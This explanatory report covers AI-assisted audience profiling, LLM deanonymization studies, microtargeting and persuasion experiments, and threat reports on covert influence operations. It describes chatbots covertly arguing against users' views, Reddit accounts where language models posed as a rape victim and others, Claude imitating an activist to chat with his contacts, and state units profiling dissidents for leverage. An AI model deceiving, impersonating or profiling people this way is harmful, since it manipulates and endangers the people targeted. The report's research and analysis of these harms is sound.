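Software that is more accurate for some segments of an audience than for others can report false differences between them. Suppose two languages are spoken in Ana's town, and half the speakers of each oppose the bus cut. The software recognizes every opponent who writes in the majority language but only 70 percent of those who write in the minority language, and it never labels a supporter as an opponent. It will report 50 percent opposition among majority-language speakers and 35 percent among minority-language speakers. A mapmaker can discover this error only by comparing the software's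 labels for a sample of people in each language with their survey answers.

### Traits, public opinions and openness to persuasion

Carla's age is a trait, and her support for the bus cut is an opinion she has expressed in public. Neither shows whether an argument could change her mind. Mapmakers often treat traits and opinions as the same kind of information.

Classifying a statement as left-leaning or right-leaning is relatively easy. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), a Llama model did this with 98 percent accuracy on one set of examples and 84.5 percent on another. Both figures measure accuracy in classifying statements, which may not match the beliefs of the people who make them.

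Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, compared the tweets of 1,129 people with their survey answers on four subjects. Labels based on tweets identified most people who took a side, but in some cases they also put many people on the wrong side or assigned a side to people who had none. Human readers made these mistakes too, so a better language model would not necessarily fix them. The labels and survey answers differed because some people tweeted and answered the survey at different times, some tweets reflected something other than what the survey asked, and both respondents and readers made errors.

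People also adjust what they say to suit their audience. Participants surveyed for *Silence and Noise* (2026) reported that their public posts differed from their private beliefs, and said they felt inclined to conform. About 29 percent said they exaggerated their opinions on social media. A map based on posts could therefore show two hostile camps when many people hold milder views.

Openness to persuasion is the difference between what people would think with a message and without it, so measuring it takes an experiment. Suppose a campaign against a cut in bus service can send leaflets to bus riders or to drivers. The leaflets would raise opposition from 90 to 91 percent among riders and from 40 to 45 percent among drivers. Software that predicts opposition would direct the leaflets to riders, although the same number of leaflets would persuade five times as many drivers. The campaign also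 cannot assume that people with moderate opinions are the easiest to persuade, since some of them may not care about buses.

### Linking pseudonymous accounts to people

A profile can contain enough detail to identify its owner. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a description of each user. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67 percent, and named the wrong person 25 times. It cost one to four dollars per profile to run.

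In a larger test, researchers used software to match LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The software identified 45 percent of the people when the researchers required 99 percent of its matches to be correct. An older method that didn't use language models identified 0.1 percent.

Some people were much harder to identify. When the researchers split each Reddit user's film discussions into two profiles, the software could match the profiles of only 2.8 percent of users at 99 percent precision. Posting more increased the risk of identification. At 90 percent precision, the software matched 3 percent of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48 percent of those with ten or more.

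Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous. They expect the rate of wrong identifications to stay about the same for other users, but precision would fall if there were fewer correct ones. With 25 mistakes, for example, it would fall from 90 to 67 percent if there were 50 correct identifications instead of 226.

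Rarity also matters here, because many accounts have no match in the pool. The researchers extend the precision formula to

precision = m·t / (m·t + m·w + (1−m)·f)

where m is the share of accounts that have a match. Among those, the software matches a share t correctly and a share w to the wrong person. It also gives a false match to a share f of the accounts that have none. Suppose t is 50 percent and w and f are both 3 percent. If every account has a match, precision is 94 percent. If only one in 100 does, it is 14 percent.

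Software can compensate by answering only when it is very sure. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the software could still find 9 percent of those matches, and 90 percent of the matches it reported would be correct. That would require it to falsely match only about one in a million of the other accounts. The researchers tested 5,000 accounts without a match, too few to establish such a low rate. Even if the software falsely matched none of them, the actual rate of false matches could be as high as 6 in 10,000, and at that rate more than 98 percent of its reported matches would be wrong.

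### Harm from right and wrong labels

Correctly inferring a trait can hurt someone who had reasons to keep it private. Lermen and colleagues name activists, abuse survivors and whistleblowers among those who depend on anonymity, and governments already use such profiles for surveillance. Being careful offers limited protection. Kosinski and colleagues warn that avoiding explicitly gay content may not be enough to hide one's sexual orientation, and cite earlier research that predicted it from a person's position in a network of friends.

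A wrong label can be as dangerous as a correct one if others believe it. Kosinski and colleagues give the example of a retailer that predicted which customers were pregnant from their purchases and sent them offers. In a family that punishes pregnancy outside marriage, a mistaken offer could have terrible consequences. People can rarely correct wrong labels because they usually don't know the labels exist.

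Some labels are based on very little evidence. The models that Alizadeh and colleagues tested described the owners of suspended accounts even though only a name and profile picture were visible. Anyone who used those descriptions would mostly be acting on stereotypes.

Campaigns have little reason to reduce such errors, since a wrong label may waste only an advertisement. A more accurate tool mislabels fewer people but reveals the actual traits and opinions of more. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* raises a similar concern about calibration, because reliable confidence scores make a profiling tool look more trustworthy and easier to deploy.

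A campaign can often avoid inferring sensitive traits. The group defending Ana's bus route could ask residents whether they ride the bus, which would give it more useful segments than guesses about their age, race or politics.

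## How much targeting adds to persuasion

Once a campaign has sorted its audience into segments, it can send each segment a different message. In experiments, tailored messages often change minds, but so do generic ones. Segmenting is worthwhile only if tailored messages persuade more effectively than the best single message sent to everyone.

### The gain from targeting

Let τ_i(m) be the effect of message m on person i, meaning that person's opinion after seeing the message minus the opinion they would have held without it. The gain from targeting is

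G = E[max_m τ_i(m)] − max_m E[τ_i(m)]

where E is the average over the audience. In the first term, each person gets the message that works best on them. In the second, everyone gets the message with the highest average effect.

Suppose the group defending Ana's bus route has two leaflets, one about getting to the hospital and one about traffic. Half the town's adults are over 50. The leaflets raise opposition to the cut by these amounts, in percentage points:

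| | Hospital leaflet | Traffic leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 6 | 2 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 5 |
| Everyone | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The best single leaflet gains 4.5 points. Giving each age group its better leaflet gains 5.5, so targeting adds 1 point. If the two numbers for younger people were swapped, the hospital leaflet would be best for everyone and targeting would add nothing, even though older people would still respond more strongly to it. Differences in how strongly people respond can help a campaign decide whom to contact, but they don't justify different wording.

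G can't be negative, because a campaign that knows every effect can always send everyone the same message, but real campaigns have to guess. If software infers the age group correctly 80 percent of the time, the gain in the example falls from 1 point to 0.4. If it is right less than two thirds of the time, the campaign would do better to send everyone the hospital leaflet.

### Why the gain is hard to measure

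People seem to differ less in their reactions to political messages than campaigners expect. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) describes research in which political messages moved different kinds of people in broadly similar ways. One paper it cites covered 59 experiments on political advertising and found small effects regardless of the message or the receiver. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that campaign staff mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters.

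Detecting small differences in persuasion takes very large samples. An experiment can test which of two leaflets works better by comparing average opinions. Testing whether the answer depends on age means comparing the difference between the leaflets in one age group with the difference in the other, each measured on half as many people. That doubles the standard error, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many people. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, an experiment needs about 28,000 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-point difference between the leaflets. It needs about 113,000 for the same chance of detecting that this difference is 1 point larger in one age group than in the other. Asking people's opinions before they see a leaflet reduces both numbers.

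Small experiments can also show a gain where none exists. Even if both leaflets work equally well on everyone, chance will put one slightly ahead in each age group. An analyst who picks the winners and calculates the gain from the same data will never get a negative result. For a fair test, the analyst has to pick the messages using one set of people and measure the gain on another.

### Cambridge Analytica and personality

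Public concern about microtargeting grew after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data on 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 American presidential election. It is unclear whether the firm's advertisements worked, although news coverage suggested that such methods could sway elections. A campaign that matches advertisements to personality also has to infer voters' personalities, which Kosinski and colleagues could do only roughly from Facebook Likes.

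Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, reported four later studies in which matching advertisements to personality gave a consistent but small advantage. They estimated that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000, counting people as persuaded if they rated the advertisement above the midpoint of a persuasiveness scale. People can call an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds, which is why *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that pop-up warnings did not eliminate the advantage of targeting.

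### The dispute over early experiments

Ben Tappin and four colleagues ran a fair test of targeting in 2022, described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. More than 23,000 people either watched one of many video advertisements or received only basic information about a policy. The researchers trained a model on the results to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. They then took participants from a new group of more than 5,000 and showed each one the model's choice, the best advertisement overall or a random one.

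Targeting by one trait, such as party, was up to 70 percent more effective than the best single advertisement. Targeting by more traits, up to four, added nothing. The 70 percent is relative to a small effect, so if the best advertisement moved opinion by 2 points, targeting would move it by up to 3.4 points. The benefit differed substantially between the two policies tested and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, points out that a company selling goods learns from each purchase whether its targeting worked, while political campaigns rarely get feedback that reliable.

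Hackenburg and Margetts instead had GPT-4 do the tailoring. It wrote 200-word messages on four issues for 8,587 Americans, using up to nine of their self-reported traits.

| Message | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Generic | 6.20 |
| Tailored to the reader's real traits | 4.83 |
| Tailored to false traits | 3.12 |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, although the generic message did significantly better on two of the four issues. Messages tailored to nine traits were no more persuasive than messages tailored to one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what different groups believe, or written for stereotypes of them.

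Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found the opposite. Messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles had significantly more influence than messages without personalization. The 1,788 participants were split across seven sub-studies, about 255 in each, which is very few for measuring a gain from targeting.

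Teeny and Matz warned in a letter against reading the GPT-4 result as proof that AI can't improve personalized persuasion. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed and said they had never claimed it was proof. The p-value they reported for the difference between tailored and generic messages implies a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so a true gain from tailoring of up to about 0.8 points would be consistent with their data.

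Other experiments have mostly found little or no gain. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, but found no evidence that customized messages beat a single generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more donations than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals personalized to the wrong traits did worse than generic ones in both studies, so a campaign that relies on inferred traits risks being less persuasive than one that uses generic appeals.

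*Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?* (Sorace, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) compares climate messages tailored to individuals with a single message for everyone. The researchers asked a representative British sample to choose between messages made of randomly combined parts. They used the answers to build one message from the most popular parts and to train a model that assembled a different message for each person. In a new sample, the single message raised support for net zero policies from 42 to 52 percent. The individual messages did better than the single message only among people who already favored climate action.

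Targeting lowered support among people shown messages the model predicted they would dislike by more than it raised support among people shown messages it predicted they would like. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) criticizes much research on social media because averages over a whole population can hide such effects on the people a campaign targets.

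### Personal data in conversations with AI

A chatbot can answer objections, so personal data might be more useful to it than to someone writing an advertisement. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. Some of the human and GPT-4 opponents received the participant's age, gender, politics and similar details. Participants had 81 percent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent's side after debating GPT-4 with those details than after debating a person without them. That comparison changes both the debater and the data, so it doesn't isolate the gain from targeting.

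In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much targeting adds to persuasion, using a sample large enough to detect the gain. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on conversations that also included demographic and political details. The table compares the gain from personal data with the gains from other ways to make a model more persuasive.

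| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Using personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

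The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, and personal data increased that effect by about 5 percent. No method of personalization added more than 1 point in any of the experiments, possibly because people reveal what matters to them as they talk, which leaves less for a profile to add. Participants provided the personal data themselves, so traits inferred from posts would probably help even less.

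Models that made more factual claims were more persuasive, but the claims were often less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested personalized arguments on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. In some, the supposed author was a rape victim, a trauma counselor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

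The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. For personalized replies, a language model first inferred the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. Generic replies used only the post itself. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had done well in the forum. A reply succeeded if the poster awarded it a "delta", the forum's mark for a comment that changed their view. In a draft summary, the team reported success rates of about 18 percent for personalized replies, 17 percent for generic ones and 9 percent for the third kind, compared with about 3 percent for human commenters.

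The comparison with humans drew the most attention but is weak evidence, because human commenters choose which posts to answer. The comparison between personalized and generic replies was randomized, but the difference was about 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero with only a few hundred posts in the analysis. A delta also records what someone was willing to say in public, and nobody checked whether any change of mind lasted. The team decided not to publish after the protests, so outsiders can't examine the full data.

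The forum's moderators objected that its members had not consented, that its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and that the researchers had profiled people who came to discuss their views in good faith. The researchers replied that telling people would have made the experiment unrealistic, that they had checked each comment for harm, and that the findings would help communities defend themselves against malicious use. Other studies of personalized persuasion have used consenting participants, which weakens this defense because it suggests the experiment did not need deception to answer its question. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

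### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

AI can be very persuasive without a profile of its audience. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The models' instructions for changing opinions emphasized information rather than the listener's traits. The models moved opinions on British policies by about 14 points, while elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved them by 8.3 points.

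The models' advantage seems to come from the amount they write. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than coached debaters. In a separate test, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence. Among people the researchers surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

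All these participants had agreed to have a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's own view on universal basic income whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

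| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The researchers chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change. They also added a news story and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40 percent of the covert group still never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

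Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. Among people who received the covert argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one, and their effect may have faded before the final survey. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

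Velez and colleagues warn that a company could achieve more with special training or more forceful arguments, though these would be easier to detect. The experiment also covered only one issue, and its participants knew that they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive material.

### Getting attention

A message has to reach people before it can persuade them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, count both steps when they compare the cost of chatbots with that of ordinary campaigning. A simple way to combine them is

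total effect = people reached × share who pay attention × average effect on those who do

An influence map could matter more for the first two factors than for the third. If personal data makes a message 5 percent more persuasive, as in the 2025 experiments, a campaign could get the same benefit if 5 percent more people read the generic version. Bakshy and colleagues found far larger differences in reach between Twitter accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise say that exposure to online content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure.

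However, extra reach adds less if the people reached already agree or are unlikely to change their minds. A key spreader's followers may already agree with the message, because people tend to connect with others like themselves (homophily). Public posts can show who is discussing a subject, but people who bring up politics tend to have opinions that are hard to change. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

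Who delivers a message may also affect how people receive it. Most of these experiments used strangers or chatbots, while people often know or trust the accounts they follow. Hackenburg and colleagues note that text messages between friends can be unusually effective. If the same is true of reshared posts, Dev might take the hospital leaflet more seriously from Ben than from a campaign that knows his age.

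## Documented use in covert campaigns and surveillance

Outsiders learn about covert operators' influence maps from AI companies' threat reports, leaked files and journalists, because the operators don't publish them. In these accounts, influence operations use the maps to find people who will believe a message or pass it on, while security services use them to find opponents and may have no message to spread.

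### Mapping opponents

Anthropic banned 16 accounts that it links to two units working for Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit ran a social network analysis on 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. By its own count, the unit had surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year.

Both units entered what they collected into a shared case-management system called Arman. Each person's file linked their social media accounts to their national ID, beliefs and criminal record, and had a tab labeled "action" for what the state decided to do about them. Anthropic does not explain how the unit ranked accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether the 39 were organizers, popular commentators or people who tweeted often.

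Another Iranian operator exported the contents of a private Telegram group with 244 members and analyzed the links between them. Anyone who gains access to a private group can map it this way.

The surveillance vendor mentioned earlier, which labeled Iranian and Gulf users, is probably S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean company. Its platform sorted people into six groups: urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural. These groups overlap. For example, a young army officer in Tehran fits three of them. If the software gave each person only one label, the choice could be arbitrary.

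The platform also divided diaspora users into supporters and opponents of the Iranian government. Its final product was a briefing in formal Arabic, with sentiment scores for each Gulf nationality and suggested counterarguments. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the company had used the later stages of its surveillance system against real targets. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a similar S2T product, based on a leaked brochure. That report supports Anthropic's account of what the company sells.

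Some operators rank people by how easily they could be pressured or recruited. The operator who tried to recruit informants in Syria wanted information on Uyghur fighters, whom China considers terrorists. The operator had Claude profile people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned, using messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. The operator also singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Anthropic points out that only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage.

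Dossiers from the Chinese religious affairs unit served a similar purpose. They covered Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Each dossier had a section on the target's *zhuashou*, or "handles", a Communist Party term for leverage over a person. In a separate case, a police academy student had Claude name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean intercepting their petitions, summoning them for questioning or monitoring their movements.

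OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a user in China who asked for software that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyze their videos and send out risk alerts. The same group of accounts also wrote propaganda, so one team may do both kinds of work.

### Choosing whom to persuade

A commercial platform that its makers advertised as "military-grade" profiled Malaysian voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It combined census results with millions of voter records to find the places where disputes over race, religion and royalty were most sensitive.

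The campaign's delivery system was much less precise than its segmentation. The operators built the thousand or so fake accounts largely to inflate engagement figures, and one request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Artificial views don't reach voters, so the campaign could have segmented voters well and still persuaded nobody. The operators' dashboards recorded millions of likes and views, which Anthropic could not verify.

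Anthropic linked another operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. The operators sorted people inside Iran by traits such as city and arrest history, analyzed about 52,000 archived messages, and wrote psychological profiles of dozens of individuals. They also had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize they were talking to Claude.

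The operators impersonated a trusted person rather than persuading one to pass on their message, so they exploited his contacts' trust without his consent. Anthropic does not report whether any of the contacts changed their views.

An operation that Anthropic attributes with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates concentrated on people with formal power. It ran about 300 fake influencer accounts in a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. It also compiled dossiers on 18 members of the European Parliament, prominent journalists, and United Nations experts who had criticized the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. Members of parliament can be identified without analyzing reshares, but it is harder to work out which ones might be receptive and why. Anthropic could not confirm that the dossiers reached their intended readers.

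OpenAI's reports mostly describe simpler methods of choosing targets. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who asked which American states had the most federal agencies and officials. They also drafted emails offering paid consulting work to state officials and policy analysts, and based one on screenshots of the recipient's LinkedIn profile. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone replied. These users chose people by job title, which does not require mapping their networks.

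### The GoLaxy documents

The most detailed plans for influence mapping come from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a national security adviser at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents. Goldstein and the political scientist Brett Benson revealed them in the New York Times that August. They later released the archive to the public in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

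Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) reports that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 sitting members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. GoLaxy also appeared to be tracking thousands of right-wing influencers. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes the 117 lawmakers as Republicans.

The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), which summarizes a later analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab, gives different numbers. It describes an American elections dashboard with data on all members of the 117th Congress (2021–2023), more than 4,000 political figures and 5,000 journalists. That Congress had 535 voting members, so an earlier reader may have mistaken the 117 in its name for a count of people. Alternatively,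 the archive might contain two separate lists.

The Taiwanese material is more extensive. It includes files on the careers, education and religion of 170 politicians, and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one per resident. Another database links political parties to their leaders and has a field for each party's attitude toward China. Much of this comes from government or organizational records. Social media would add information about current opinions and contacts.

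GoLaxy's closest equivalent to a list of key spreaders covers Hong Kong. The company says it filtered 180,000 Twitter users down to about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders around the time of the 2020 national security law. Without an error rate, the size of the list is a poor guide to its quality. Suppose 1,800 of the users were really organizers, and the software found 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. The resulting list would be about as long as GoLaxy's, but it would have 1,440 organizers and 1,782 other people, so more than half the names would be wrong.

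Another project planned to sort people mentioned in Taiwan-related news into hardliners, friendly figures, swing figures and objective figures, with at least 1,000 key people in each category. Setting a minimum in advance is a poor way to measure opinion, because if only 600 people were undecided, the analysts would have to label 400 others as swing figures to meet it.

GoLaxy denied the claims when the Times asked about them. Goldstein told The Record that pages then began disappearing from the company's website, including a section on its government relationships. In August 2025, before the archive was public, Axios reported in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* that it could not independently verify the documents. The deletions suggest that the company wanted to hide its government ties, but they don't show that any particular campaign took place.

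Readers of the archive disagree about how much of the system was in use. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes Goldstein and Benson's view that AI-driven propaganda "is operational, sophisticated and already reshaping how public opinion can be manipulated". *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) reports that the accounts researchers have found were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be part of sophisticated campaigns, and that fully autonomous systems were still mostly in testing. It also reports that GoLaxy had trouble creating fake personas on platforms such as Facebook and was short of money.

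The evidence fits Ohlberg's reading better. Some of the documents appear to be pitches to the Academy's leaders, which gave the authors a reason to make the system sound finished. The pitch describes hundreds of automated accounts, while Doublethink Lab confidently tied four to the company. More may have escaped notice, since convincing fake accounts are hard to find. There is even less evidence that the American profiles were used. In *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, The Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived*, Cook says only that they might serve future espionage or influence campaigns.

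Ohlberg also argues that GoLaxy is typical of a large industry. Chinese hospitals, courts, universities and local governments buy software that warns them about online criticism, and since 2016 the central government has required government units to respond to it promptly. Some of the same companies now monitor foreign platforms. Even if GoLaxy's plans failed, its customers could go to many competitors.

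### Accounts run by AI agents

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts. According to The Jerusalem Post's report on the investigation, the agents used Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. They opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information about politics and current events. American officials said this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

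The Times traced the Israeli activity to two private firms. One of them, IntelEye, is a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. It ran about 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an election. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said IntelEye "does not operate influence campaigns" and was testing how people could misuse poorly protected models. He said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, only about 1,000 of which worked, and that the agents' comments were not very successful at boosting engagement.

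The Times and IntelEye agree on the approximate number of accounts but disagree about their purpose. Posting on both sides could have been a test, an attempt to inflame an argument, or a demonstration for customers. If it was research, it involved real users who had not agreed to take part, as did the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit.

Agents may still be uncommon among the best-known operators. *More sophistication, less slop*, Two Six Technologies' analysis of Russian and Chinese activity on X, found no major increase in inauthentic accounts from 2024 to 2026. Each country had between 5,000 and 11,000 active at a time, and they halved their number of posts. The company concludes that these operators are reusing old accounts rather than widely using agents to create new ones. The Times investigation covered several platforms and other groups, so the findings don't conflict, but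 the analysis suggests that the cases the Times found are not yet the norm.

### How far campaigns spread

Threat investigators usually report reach on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, created for the Brookings Institution in 2020. It has six categories:

1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading to new communities.
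3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

These are ratings from the two companies' 2026 reports.

| Operation | Rated by | Category | Main channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Anthropic | 1 | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
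| Chinese posts about American technology policy | OpenAI | 1 | Fake accounts on X |
| Malaysian voter-targeting platform | Anthropic | 2 | Its own fake accounts and news site |
| MEK-linked operation | Anthropic | 2 | The group's own media and amplifier accounts |
| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | Anthropic | 2 | Its own sites and accounts |
| UAE-directed campaign | Anthropic | 3 | Several social media platforms |
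| Russian promotion of a supposed think tank | OpenAI | 3 (low end) | Social media, including Telegram |
| Content farm linked to the Russian network Rybar | OpenAI | 3 (top end) | Large Telegram and X accounts |
| Defense of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | OpenAI | 4 (low end) | Regional news sites |
| Russian articles for African readers | OpenAI | 4 (low end) | African news sites |
| Russian-run content in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | 4 | FM radio, Telegram and local news |
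| Russian front research center in Latin America | OpenAI | 5 | A center with unwitting local staff |

The last case appears in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that this was the first Category Five operation OpenAI has disrupted. The Russian operators hired people in Latin America to do research. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that these people worked in good faith, without knowing whom they worked for. Much of what the center published was the hired researchers' original work.

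The three operations in the table with the most detailed maps of voters or individuals received ratings of 2, 2 and 3. Those rated 4 or 5 relied on radio, news sites or a real-looking institution. The twelve cases show that operators can reach outside audiences without any known ranking of accounts. They don't rule out that maps help, because there are few of them and companies chose which ones to publicize.

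The scale measures how content travels, not how many people see it. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, while the Argentine operation's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten engagements. The Argentine operation still rates higher because news sites published some of its articles. A higher category also doesn't mean that the content changed anyone's mind.

In the Rybar case, OpenAI reports that a user generated seven tweets from one prompt, and six X accounts each posted one. The most-viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes from this small, uncontrolled comparison that the accounts' audiences probably mattered more than the AI-written text.

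The ratio of views was about 2,600 to 1, compared with about 725 to 1 for followers. Follower count therefore explains much of the difference, but the larger account also got more than three times as many views per follower. The wording, the timing or X's recommendations might explain the rest. This is the closest the 2026 reports come to testing the basic assumption behind influence maps, that the choice of account matters, but the comparison was accidental and involved only six tweets.

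Covert campaigns can post heavily and still draw little engagement. An individual linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on what they called "cyber special operations". One report said a unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3 percent, got more than 300 shares or comments. Some of that engagement may have come from the operation's own accounts.

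### What companies and leaks can show

AI companies can see people planning a campaign, which social media platforms often can't. However, Anthropic can't see an operation once it goes live, so it relies on public posts and other companies' data to measure reach. An early ban can keep a campaign's rating low by stopping it before it gains an audience. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can observe operators who run models on their own computers, as some police units do, according to the Chinese reports.

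Much of the remaining evidence comes from the operators, who have reasons to exaggerate. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their bosses. An employee who needs continued funding will prefer to report success, as will a vendor who needs customers. Admissions of failure, such as the low engagement on the 50,000 posts, are therefore more believable.

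Almost none of this evidence concerns accuracy. The companies don't report checking whether the operators' labels match what the profiled people believe, or whether the accounts on a list spread more content than others. They also don't measure opinions before and after a campaign. The cases document what operators wanted and how much work they did, but the experiments on ordinary users are better evidence of whether such methods persuade anyone.

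### Harm without an audience

Anthropic says that most of the influence content it found drew little or no authentic engagement. In 2024 Nimmo had already argued that AI helps operators write and translate but doesn't solve their main problem, distribution. He told NPR in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that they will struggle without a way to put content in front of people credibly. The ratings mostly support him for campaigns that try to change public opinion.

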